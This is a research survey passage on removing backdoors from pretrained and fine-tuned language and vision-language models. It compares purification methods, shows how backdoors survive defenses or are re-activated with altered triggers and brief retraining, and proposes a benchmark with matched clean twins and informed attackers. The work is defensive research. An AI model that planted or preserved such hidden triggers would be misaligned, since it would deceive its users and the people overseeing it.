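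The evidence for the first half of that conclusion is thin. It comes from a comparison of two models that differ in architecture, pretraining and size. Pivotal Tuning also failed on four of the six ImageNet backdoors in the much smaller ResNet-18 when the defender had the same 1%, but it succeeded on those four with 2.5%. More data might have helped on CLIP too. The trusted images also covered only a narrow part of what CLIP had learned, and their number was about 0.003% of the number of pairs in its training set.

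### Reference weights

A defender who has the public weights that the attacker fine-tuned can work on the update $\Delta W = W_{\text{suspect}} - W_{\text{base}}$ alone, as OrthoPurify does. The update contains both the backdoor and whatever useful skill the fine-tuning taught, so the defender still has to separate them. But the defender no longer has to search through all the knowledge in the model, which is why OrthoPurify could use 64 clean examples while PAR used 250,000.

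Fine-mixing, a method for fine-tuned language models, separates the two by shrinking everything and relearning the useful part. The defender mixes the suspect weights with the clean pretrained ones and then fine-tunes the mixture on a small clean dataset. In the simplest kind of mixture, the defender keeps a share $\rho$ of the update:

$$W_{\text{mix}} = W_{\text{base}} + \rho\,\Delta W$$

In the earlier rank-one example, the trigger raised a layer's total by 10. With $\rho=0.3$ it raises the total by 3, which may no longer be enough to produce the attacker's output. The useful part of the update also shrinks to 30%, but fine-tuning on clean data can rebuild it without rebuilding the backdoor, because clean data barely changes the response to the trigger. The defender needs enough task data to relearn the skill, and a strong backdoor may survive a mild mixture.

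ProtoPurify, the method that *Plato's Form* proposes, tries to identify the malicious part of the update by comparing it with backdoors the defender has made. The procedure has four steps:

1. The defender fine-tunes the clean base model twice on the same public dataset with the same settings, once with a planted backdoor and once without. The difference between the two results is a "backdoor vector", covering all the weights.
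2. After repeating this with several attacks and datasets, the defender averages the vectors for each dataset into a prototype and picks the prototype most similar in direction to the suspect model's update.
3. The defender compares the update with the prototype layer by layer. The similarity is low and stable in the early layers and then jumps, at layer 4 or 6 in two of the tests. The defender leaves the layers before the jump untouched.
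4. In the remaining layers, the defender splits each update matrix into rank-one components with a singular value decomposition, and shrinks the components that align unusually well with the prototype by 90% to 100%.

The first step needs the clean twin because, without it, the vector also contains ordinary learning. Purification with prototypes built from the backdoored models alone left attack success rates of 46% to 74% on a sentiment dataset and destroyed the model's accuracy on an emotion dataset.

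The main test covered Llama3-8B and Mistral-7B with four attacks on five text-classification datasets, and the prototypes never came from the dataset under test. The average ASR after purification was about 10% on Llama and 14% on Mistral, a large reduction given that nearly all the undefended ASRs were above 70%. These results are weaker than *Plato's Form* claims, which is ASRs below 10% with less than a 3% loss of clean performance. In its own table, the ASR was below 10% in 16 of the 40 cases and reached 33.1% in the worst one, and accuracy fell by nine points in one case on Llama. In the same tests, CROW, which uses no reference weights, left an average ASR of about 35% on Llama.

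Prototypes built only from classification tasks also transferred to chat models, where ProtoPurify reduced the ASRs of three attacks from 59.5–100% to 6–9%. Two of those attacks were not among the four in the classification tests, so the method doesn't seem to need a prototype of the exact attack it is removing.

Once the prototypes exist, purifying a model takes 5 to 10 minutes and no training. Purifying two clean fine-tuned models lowered their accuracy by 1.6 and 2.6 points, a moderate loss for a precaution.

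### When the base checkpoint is the suspect

Fine-mixing, OrthoPurify and ProtoPurify all assume that the base model is clean. If the attacker backdoored the checkpoint that everyone downloads, the backdoor is in $W_{\text{base}}$, and the difference $\Delta W$ contains only what happened afterwards. ProtoPurify returns

$$W^* = W_{\text{base}} + \sum_i \lambda_i^*\, a_i b_i^\top$$

where $a_i b_i^\top$ are the components of the update and $\lambda_i^*$ their strengths after shrinking. Even if the defender sets every $\lambda_i^*$ to zero, the result is $W_{\text{base}}$, with its backdoor intact. Fine-mixing with $\rho=0$ and OrthoPurify with every direction removed end at the same place.

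A defender might look for other reference weights. An independently trained model of the same architecture won't work, because subtraction works only if each weight has the same role in both models. Swapping two neurons together with their connections leaves a network's behavior unchanged, so separately trained networks need not store the same feature in the same position. An earlier checkpoint from the same training run would be a better match, and some developers publish these. But a checkpoint helps only if it was saved before training reached the poisoned data, and the defender can't easily know whether it was.

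A defender can still use an independent model's outputs as a reference. CleanGen compares token probabilities but doesn't change the weights. According to *Plato's Form*, W2SDefense trains a small clean model, then uses it as a teacher while fine-tuning a few of the suspect model's parameters. These approaches don't require matching weights, but the defender has to trust another model.

| Method | What the model is compared with | Usable when the base checkpoint is suspect? |
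|---|---|---|
| Fine-mixing, OrthoPurify, ProtoPurify | Clean base weights | No |
| W2SDefense | A small clean teacher's behavior | Yes, if the teacher is clean |
| Pivotal Tuning, PAR | A frozen copy of the suspect model | Yes |
| CROW, CLP | Nothing | Yes |

"Usable" means only that the defender has what the method requires. It doesn't mean that the method works on backdoors learned during pretraining.

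### Patronus: searching a pretrained model for its triggers

*Patronus* (Zhao, Zhao et al., 2025) starts from a suspect pretrained language model and assumes that the defender has only a small amount of clean general text. The attacks it considers, NeuBA and POR, train a text encoder to output one fixed vector whenever a text contains a certain trigger word. When a user later trains a classifier on top of the encoder, the classifier tends to put all texts with the trigger in the same class. The attacker doesn't need to know the user's task.

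This leaves a strong signature. In a clean version of BERT, a widely used text encoder, adding a trigger word barely changed the output, with a cosine similarity of 0.97 between the outputs before and after. In a backdoored version, the similarity was 0.08. The outputs for two different texts with the same trigger had a similarity of 0.99 in the backdoored model and 0.65 in the clean one.

Patronus searches for words that produce this pattern. It starts from random words, inserts them into clean texts, and uses gradients to estimate which replacements would pull texts with the same word together and push them away from clean texts and texts with other words. After five rounds, it had found 99% to 100% of the single-token triggers and 77% to 86% of the whole-word triggers made of several tokens.

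The defender then trains the encoder $M_\theta$ to ignore the triggers $t_k$ it found:

$$\min_\theta\ \sum_{k,i}\big\|M_\theta(x_i\oplus t_k)-M_\theta(x_i)\big\|^2+\lambda\sum_{k,i}\big\|M_\theta(x_i)-M_{\text{frozen}}(x_i)\big\|^2$$

Here $x_i\oplus t_k$ is the clean text $x_i$ with trigger $t_k$ inserted. The first sum makes triggered and clean texts produce the same output. The second keeps the output on clean texts close to that of $M_{\text{frozen}}$, a frozen copy of the suspect model. The defender thus relies on the suspect model only for its behavior on clean text, which a backdoor by definition leaves normal. The procedure uses no labels and no data from the user's task.

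Zhao and colleagues purified a backdoored BERT and then trained it on nine classification tasks. The table averages their results for one version of the POR attack.

| | Mean ASR | Mean accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Backdoored, no defense | 91.0% | 85.6% |
| Fine-Pruning | 45.6% | 85.3% |
| Patronus, no task data | 13.4% | 85.8% |
| Clean BERT, never backdoored | 11.5% | 85.8% |

Patronus came close to the clean model's ASR of 11.5%, which is the floor. On offensive language detection, even the clean model had an ASR of 30.9%. In the published results for the other version of POR, Patronus's figures for four tasks are copies of its figures for four others, so that row can't support the claim.

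The search misses some triggers made of several tokens. Zhao and colleagues argue that this doesn't matter, because all triggers lead to a shared region of the output space that purification dismantles. This fits poorly with their observation that different triggers form clearly separate clusters. The averages don't distinguish triggers that the search found from those it missed, so a missed trigger might still work after purification.

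The method also depends on the signature. A backdoor that makes a chat model comply with harmful requests produces a different answer for each request, so it may not map every triggered text to the same point. A search over single words could also miss a trigger that is a phrase or a topic.

### Self-purification of diffusion language models

*Self-Purification Mitigates Backdoors in Multimodal Diffusion Language Models* (Wan, Li and colleagues, 2026) proposes DiSP, a method that needs no outside clean data and no second model. A diffusion language model starts with an answer made entirely of masked tokens and fills them in over several steps, rather than writing from left to right. The multimodal versions also take images as input and still perform well when some of the image tokens are masked.

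DiSP uses this to make the backdoored model correct its own training data. For each training example, the defender estimates how much the model's first prediction would change if a mask replaced image token $i$:

$$s_i=\tfrac12\,\Delta e_i^\top J_i^\top F J_i\,\Delta e_i$$

The vector $\Delta e_i$ is the difference between the token and the mask, $J_i$ describes how the model's output scores respond to changes in that token, and $F$ weights those changes by how much they alter the predicted probabilities. The defender masks the tokens with the highest scores, lets the model write a new answer, and replaces the old answer in the dataset with the new one. If the trigger was among the masked tokens, the new answer is normal. Fine-tuning on the rewritten dataset then removes the backdoor.

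Wan and colleagues report that this reduced ASRs from over 90% to typically below 5%. Masking 45% of the image tokens lowered the models' scores on MMMU, a test of questions about images, to 89–91% of their unmasked level. With 75% masked, the ASR of a refusal backdoor rose slightly, probably because a model given so little of the image declines to answer anyway.

They also found that rewriting the answers removed backdoors better than training only on the clean part of the dataset. The three-weight example suggests why. The rewritten dataset still contains triggered images, now with normal answers, so training produces a direct gradient on the model's response to the trigger.

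The method therefore replaces trusted data with the complete poisoned training set, which few defenders have. It suits a developer who trained on data from an untrusted source and still controls the training, but someone who downloads the finished checkpoint can't use it because they have no triggered images to relabel.

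## What a benchmark for pretrained checkpoints needs

Most comparisons between small classifiers and large pretrained models change size, architecture, training history, trigger and trusted data at once, so they can't show which of these makes purification fail. A benchmark could separate their effects if its organizers planted the backdoors themselves and varied one thing at a time. It would also need a stricter test than a low attack success rate (ASR), because a model with a low ASR can retain much of its backdoor.

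### When a model counts as purified

*Breaking the False Sense of Security in Backdoor Defense through Re-Activation Attack* (Zhu, Liang and Wu, 2024) found that a slightly altered version of the original trigger often works on a model that a defense appears to have repaired. The paper tested small image classifiers and CLIP. After CleanCLIP, four attacks on CLIP had an average attack success rate of 26.84% with the original trigger and 80.46% with an altered one.

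They also compared the neurons most affected by the trigger before and after each defense, and scored the result from 0 (like a clean model) to 1 (like the backdoored model). Feature Shift Tuning left an average ASR of only 2.40% on CIFAR-10 but scored high on this scale. It replaces the final layer, so the rest of the network may still respond to the trigger without affecting the new layer's output.

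Small changes to an image can fool any classifier, so part of the effect has nothing to do with backdoors. With full access to the weights, the same procedure made a clean ResNet-18 choose the target class for 85.00% of CIFAR-10 images, compared with 93.92% for defended models. On Tiny ImageNet, the figures were 39.76% for the clean model and 71.04% for defended models. Only the excess over the clean model is evidence of a surviving backdoor, and it was about 9 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 31 on Tiny ImageNet.

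In *Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense*, Min, Qin and colleagues (2024), whose group designed Feature Shift Tuning, tested whether purification survives further training. They trained purified classifiers for five more epochs on 1,000 images, a few of which had the trigger and the attacker's label. These triggered images numbered less than 1% of those in the original attack, or fewer than 25 for CIFAR-10 at a 5% poisoning rate. The average ASR rose by about 82 points for models purified with ANP and about 85 for those purified with Feature Shift Tuning. Clean models given the same training kept a low ASR, so the purified models were recovering something they had already learned.

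For comparison, Min and colleagues fine-tuned backdoored models on real triggered images with correct labels. A defender can't do this without knowing the trigger, but it provides a reference point for thorough removal. On a ResNet-18, the average ASR was 1.34% after this treatment and 2.22% after the attempt to restore the backdoor.

Min and colleagues explain the difference by mixing the weights of the backdoored and purified models in varying proportions. For ordinary methods, the ASR of the mixture rose above 20% when more than half of it came from the backdoored weights. After training on real triggered images, the ASR stayed low until the backdoored share passed 80%. The ordinary methods had therefore removed the working backdoor but left the weights close to ones that had it. Their own method moves the model further along this line, away from the backdoored weights, and left an average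 ASR of 4.55% on CIFAR-10 and 7.48% on Tiny ImageNet after the restoration attempt. All of these models were convolutional classifiers, so it is unclear how far the results extend to transformers.

A user who never trains on poisoned data won't restore a backdoor this way, so a model that fails this test isn't necessarily dangerous as it stands. A benchmark should report the result but not require a pass to count purification as successful. It should treat tests with altered triggers the same way, because their results depend on how hard the tester searches for such triggers.

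A definition based on what the model does is easier to defend. Kim, Lampos and Drayson (2026), in *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack*, write $p_\theta(\cdot\mid x)$ for the suspect model's probabilities over responses to a prompt $x$, $\tau(x)$ for the prompt with the trigger, and $\theta'$ for the repaired weights. They want

$$p_{\theta'}(\cdot\mid\tau(x))\approx p_\theta(\cdot\mid x)\qquad\text{and}\qquad p_{\theta'}(\cdot\mid x)\approx p_\theta(\cdot\mid x)$$

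The first condition requires the repaired model to answer a triggered prompt as if the trigger weren't there. A language model that only rewords its refusal fails, as does a classifier that labels a stop sign with a trigger sticker as a warning sign, though both can have an attack success rate (ASR) of zero. The repair method proposed with this definition requires the trigger, so it isn't purification, but the definition applies to any method.

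The definition has one weakness, which is that it takes the suspect model as its standard of normal behavior. An attack can change a model's ordinary answers too. A clean twin is a better standard. This is a model that the organizers train in the same way as the backdoored one, but with the poisoned examples left out. A checkpoint then counts as purified if it meets four conditions:

1. On triggered inputs, it produces the attacker's output at most two percentage points more often than its clean twin does, after allowing for sampling error.
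2. It scores about as well on triggered inputs as on the same inputs without the trigger.
3. It loses no more than two points on any single task in a broad set.
4. It still meets the first two conditions after a user fine-tunes it on clean data for a new task.

The third condition rules out averages because a repair can damage one ability and leave the rest intact. Kim and colleagues removed the direction in a language model's activations that carried a backdoor for hostile answers, and the model then complied with more harmful requests. The backdoor direction overlapped with the directions the model uses to refuse. Most of the overlap was with the weaker refusal directions, so protecting only the strongest wasn't enough, and their method protects four. A test that covers only school subjects and common sense would miss this damage.

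The fourth condition deals with backdoors like Jin and colleagues', which were almost invisible until the user fine-tuned the model.

### How many triggered inputs and how many runs

An ASR of 0% means that no attack succeeded in the sample. If the true ASR is $p$, the chance of seeing no successes in $n$ independent triggered inputs is $(1-p)^n$. The largest $p$ for which this chance is still 5% is the upper confidence limit:

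$$p_{\max}=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

| Triggered inputs, no successes | Upper limit on the ASR at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 512 | 0.58% |
| 768 | 0.39% |
| 3,000 | 0.10% |

Yang and colleagues used 512 test images for each setting of OrthoPurify. *Context-Shielded Backdoor Attack against Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes tests with 768. Either number is enough to show that an attack rarely works, but with 100 inputs, a backdoor that works once in 40 attempts could easily go unnoticed.

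Small counts above zero are even less precise. Five successes in 100 inputs give a measured ASR of 5%, but the true rate could be as high as 10%. A tester with 1,000 triggered inputs can show that the ASR is below 2% only if at most 12 of them succeed.

If the clean twin sometimes produces the attacker's output too, the tester has to estimate a difference between two rates. Suppose both models write hostile text on 10% of triggered prompts. With $n$ prompts for each model, the margin of error on the difference is about

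$$1.64\sqrt{\frac{2\times0.1\times0.9}{n}}$$

With 1,000 prompts, the margin is 2.2 points, so the benchmark couldn't establish that even a perfectly repaired model was within two points of its twin. With 5,000 prompts, the margin falls to 1 point.

Testing many settings also makes it more likely that at least one confidence limit is wrong. After OrthoPurify, no attack attempts succeeded in any of 24 combinations of model, task and attack. Each result on its own limits the ASR to 0.58% with 95% confidence, but at least one of 24 such limits is quite likely to be wrong. For 95% confidence in all 24 at once, each limit has to rise to 1.2%.

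The largest source of uncertainty is that a method may work on one backdoored model and fail on the next, and more test inputs don't reduce it. The formula above also applies to whole models. If a method succeeds on all three models in a test, it could still fail on up to 63% of such models. Ten successes out of ten lower this limit to 26%, and 59 out of 59 lower it to 5%. Abad and colleagues recommend repeating runs and reporting a mean and a measure of spread. But repeating a defense on one checkpoint measures only the defense's own randomness, so organizers also need to plant the same backdoor several times from different random seeds.

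### Which models and which backdoors

To measure the effect of size, a benchmark needs several sizes of one model family, with the same architecture and training data. The six models that Hughes and colleagues backdoored cover a wide range of sizes, but they are three Llamas from three different releases and one each from the Qwen, OLMo and Gemma families. A difference between the 4-billion-parameter Qwen and the 12-billion-parameter Gemma could come from any difference in their training. The *Context-Shielded* experiments come closer, with two sizes each of LLaVA-1.5 and Qwen3-VL. But the attacker usually trains only the small connector between the image encoder and the language model, so the comparison shows what happens when the frozen part of the model grows, not whether a backdoor is harder to remove from a larger set of trained weights.

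The benchmark also needs backdoors from both pretraining and fine-tuning, at every model size. Nearly all the successful purifications of large models removed backdoors that an attacker had added by briefly fine-tuning a clean model. Hughes and colleagues consider such backdoors unrealistic. Many of their own models were more vulnerable to ordinary jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safety training), and they doubt that anyone would deploy models like these. They propose that a backdoor is worth defending against only if the attack preserves the model's abilities and ordinary behavior. Organizers can apply this test by dropping any checkpoint that differs visibly from its clean counterpart on inputs without a trigger.

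Clean twins can also be used to measure how much purification harms a model that has no backdoor. Abad and colleagues recommend that every defense paper report this, and found that most don't discuss it. Clean models can also have weaknesses that look like backdoors. The *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* summarizes a U.S. intelligence research program on backdoors that began in 2019. Teams in the program found that models often learn false shortcuts from ordinary data, such as associating cows with grass, and an attacker could exploit these shortcuts like a planted trigger. Without a clean twin, a tester could mistake such a shortcut for a backdoor that purification failed to remove.

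Method developers shouldn't know all the triggers in advance. Publishing them all would encourage methods that, like CleanCLIP, work mainly on the kinds of trigger their designers used. The TrojAI program tested its teams' methods on data the teams couldn't see, and its final report still includes an analysis of overfitted detectors. For purification, organizers could publish some backdoored models for development and keep others secret. The secret set should include kinds of trigger that never appear in the public one, such as a topic or a writing style when the public triggers are words. If the secret triggers were just different words, a method tuned to rare words would still look general.

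### Budgets, frozen settings and informed attackers

Published methods differ widely in how much trusted data they use and whether they need clean reference weights. Abad and colleagues found that many defenses also need auxiliary models, which the defender often has to train from scratch. A ranking that ignores these differences mostly favors the methods that assume access to the most resources.

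A benchmark should therefore give every method the same amount of trusted data and the same compute limit, and rank methods that use clean reference weights separately from those that don't. The trusted examples should resemble the training data without being part of it, because someone who downloads a checkpoint rarely has the original data. A method that runs out of time or memory should be scored as a failure, not left blank.

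Developers also need to fix their hyperparameters before the test begins. Min and colleagues (2024) set their method's main hyperparameter to 0.5 for two attacks on CIFAR-10 and 0.9 for the other two, but a real defender doesn't know which attack they face. Abad and colleagues suggest giving every method either its default settings or equal tuning effort, but defaults can ruin a method on a new model, as NAD's did on ImageNet-1K. A fairer solution is for developers to fix a rule for choosing the settings in advance and submit it as code along with the method. The rule can use anything a defender would have, such as accuracy on trusted data or a test backdoor that the defender plants, as Lukas and Kerschbaum did.

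A benchmark should also include attackers who know the defense. About 67% of the defense papers at security conferences considered such an attacker, but only about 55% of those at AI conferences did. The people who design these attacks usually designed the defense too, so they have little reason to make the attack strong. OrthoPurify, for example, stopped its designers' informed attacker only after they had lowered its threshold, which a real defender wouldn't have known to do. In a benchmark, a different team should design the attack under the same compute limit after the developer has frozen the method, and the developer shouldn't be allowed to change the method in response.

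### A score that rewards broken models

How to combine results from several datasets matters as well. Abad and colleagues propose a consistency score, the Mean Absolute Difference Score (MADS), which measures how much a defense's ASR varies between datasets. For each of $E$ experiments, they take the average ASR $\mu_e$ over the datasets $D_1,\dots,D_m$ and then the average distance from it:

$$\mathrm{MADS}=\frac{1}{E\,m}\sum_{e=1}^{E}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\left|\mathrm{ASR}_e^{D_i}-\mu_e\right|$$

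A low score means a consistent defense. Suppose a defense leaves ASRs of 5%, 10% and 90% on three datasets. The mean is 35%, the distances from it are 30, 25 and 55 points, and the score is their average, 36.7. This correctly identifies a defense that doesn't carry over to the third dataset. Two useless defenses do far better:

| Effect of the defense | ASR on three datasets | Mean ASR | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
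| Works on two datasets, fails on the third | 5%, 10%, 90% | 35% | 36.7 |
| Destroys every model | 0%, 0%, 0% | 0% | 0 |
| Changes nothing | 98%, 97%, 99% | 98% | 0.7 |

This happened in their experiments. The three defenses with scores closest to zero were I-BAU, Trap and Replace, and PDB, another training-time defense. Abad and colleagues point out that on ImageNet-1K, the first two reduced clean accuracy to almost nothing and PDB failed completely. The score leaves out clean accuracy and the level of the ASR, so it makes sense only for models that have already passed a test of usefulness. Even then, the worst result over all datasets, 90% in the example above, is more informative to a defender than the spread.

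### What existing benchmarks cover

*BackdoorVLM* (2025) is a benchmark for backdoor attacks on models that take images and text. Its strength is the variety of its backdoors. It includes 12 attacks with triggers in the text, the image or both, and five kinds of target:

- refusing to answer
- adding the attacker's text to a normal answer
- complying with harmful requests
- calling one thing by another's name
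- describing every triggered image as if it were one particular image

For each target, it reports how often the model produces the attacker's output with and without the trigger. A purification benchmark could reuse all of this.

Its results also show why a benchmark should check that each backdoor works before including it. At a poisoning rate of about 1%, text triggers made LLaVA-1.5-7B refuse 100% of the time, while a BadNets patch in the image never did. A faint overlay worked on 97.3% of inputs for LLaVA but only 64.3% for Qwen2.5-VL-7B. A purification method tested on the patch would appear to succeed without doing anything.

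The clean models in *BackdoorVLM* are not matched twins of the backdoored ones. The clean LLaVA scores 106.1 on captioning, while every backdoored version scores about 126. For Qwen the gap is larger, 37.6 against about 137. Poison can't improve captioning, so the clean models are presumably the ones their developers released, while the backdoored versions had extra training on about 20,000 ordinary examples. Purification could erase most of what that training taught and still look harmless against this baseline. The clean LLaVA also complied with 35.6% of harmful requests, whereas the versions with text triggers complied with none unless the trigger was present. As with Mistral in BackdoorLLM, the attack seems to have made the model safer on prompts without the trigger, so a tester needs a matched twin to tell whether a purified model is back to normal.

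*BackdoorVLM* uses two models of the same size from different families, and its backdoors come from fine-tuning, so it can't show whether size or pretraining makes a backdoor harder to remove.

Hughes and colleagues' 2026 benchmark covers more of the requirements. It includes clean fine-tuned controls and tests on harmful requests from datasets that the attacker didn't train on. Some of its backdoored models were trained to match a clean model's activations on poisoned examples, which is a step towards informed attackers. But it was built to test whether defenders can find a trigger, and its backdoors, too, come from fine-tuning.

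TrojAI had hidden test data, and its second phase, from 2022, included rounds for removing backdoors as well as detecting them. Its final report concludes that complete removal is still unsolved, because defenders can't be sure a repaired model is clean. Together, these projects have tried most of the requirements, but none combines a single model family in several sizes with matched twins and backdoors from both stages of training.

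### A specification

The Pythia model family, which Souly and colleagues used to measure how backdoors fade, suits a first version of the benchmark. Its developers trained every model size on the same text in the same order and published many intermediate checkpoints, so organizers can poison a model partway through pretraining.

| Element | Choice |
|---|---|
| Sizes | 410 million, 1.4 billion and 6.9 billion parameters |
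| Stage of attack | Late pretraining, followed by clean pretraining; or fine-tuning of the finished model |
| Backdoors | Four kinds of trigger, each with a target that a clean model almost never produces |
| Copies | Three of each backdoor and of each clean twin, from different random seeds |
| Hidden test set | 72 backdoored checkpoints and 18 clean twins |
| Public development set | 12 backdoored checkpoints and 6 clean twins, with only two of the four kinds of trigger |
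| Defender's resources | 1,000 clean texts and two GPU-hours per checkpoint; clean base weights only for fine-tuned backdoors, in a separate ranking |
| Settings | A frozen rule, submitted as code, which the organizers run |
| Runs | Two per method and checkpoint, with different random seeds and different trusted texts |
| Triggered inputs | 1,000 per run, with at most 12 successes |
| Utility | Ten tasks, each scored separately |
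| Retest | Fine-tuning on a clean new task, then the same measurements again |

The test set would include a backdoor only if its ASR was at least 80% and its checkpoint scored within one point of the clean twin on every task. Every model size would receive the same number of poisoned texts. A method would count as succeeding on a checkpoint only if both runs met all four conditions. If it succeeded on all 72 backdoored checkpoints, the upper limit on its failure rate would be 4.1%, assuming other backdoors resemble these.

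Testing five published methods and one new one on the hidden test set takes $6\times90\times2=1{,}080$ purification runs. For each method, a separate team would also plant six backdoors designed to survive it. Running each method twice on each of its six backdoors adds 72 runs in total.

The benchmark's GPU time depends mostly on pretraining and the compute limit. The pretraining estimate assumes 2,000 training steps of 2.1 million tokens each, six arithmetic operations per parameter per token, and a GPU that sustains $4\times10^{14}$ operations per second. For fine-tuning, *Backdoor Learning in Language Models and Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports about eight minutes per epoch for 3,000 image-text pairs on one 48-gigabyte GPU, so three to five epochs take 24 to 40 minutes. Each purification run takes up to four hours: two for the method, half an hour for the new task, one hour for scoring,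 and half an hour for trying to restore the backdoor.

| Work | Number | GPU-hours each | GPU-hours in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continued pretraining, 410 million parameters | 18 | 7 | 126 |
| Continued pretraining, 1.4 billion | 18 | 25 | 450 |
| Continued pretraining, 6.9 billion | 18 | 120 | 2,160 |
| Fine-tuned checkpoints | 54 | 1 | 54 |
| Purification runs with all tests | 1,080 | 4 | 4,320 |
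| The same tests without a defense | 90 | 2 | 180 |
| Planting backdoors against each method | 36 | 2 | 72 |
| Purification runs on those backdoors | 72 | 4 | 288 |
| Total | | | 7,650 |

Failed and repeated runs add to this. The experiments that Abad and colleagues reported accounted for about 78% of the computing credits their study used. At the same ratio, the total here would be about 9,800 GPU-hours, or roughly $25,000 at an assumed price of $2.50 per hour. Once the organizers have built the checkpoints and published the baseline results, testing one more method would take about 800 GPU-hours, or $2,000 at the same price.

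The specification doesn't cover chat models, because Pythia models aren't trained to refuse harmful requests. A version for chat models would need another model family and a refusal test among its tasks. The specification also poisons the last stretch of pretraining, which only approximates a backdoor that the model learned from the start. Training a single 6.9-billion-parameter checkpoint from scratch would take about 8,600 GPU-hours by the same arithmetic, more than everything in the table combined.
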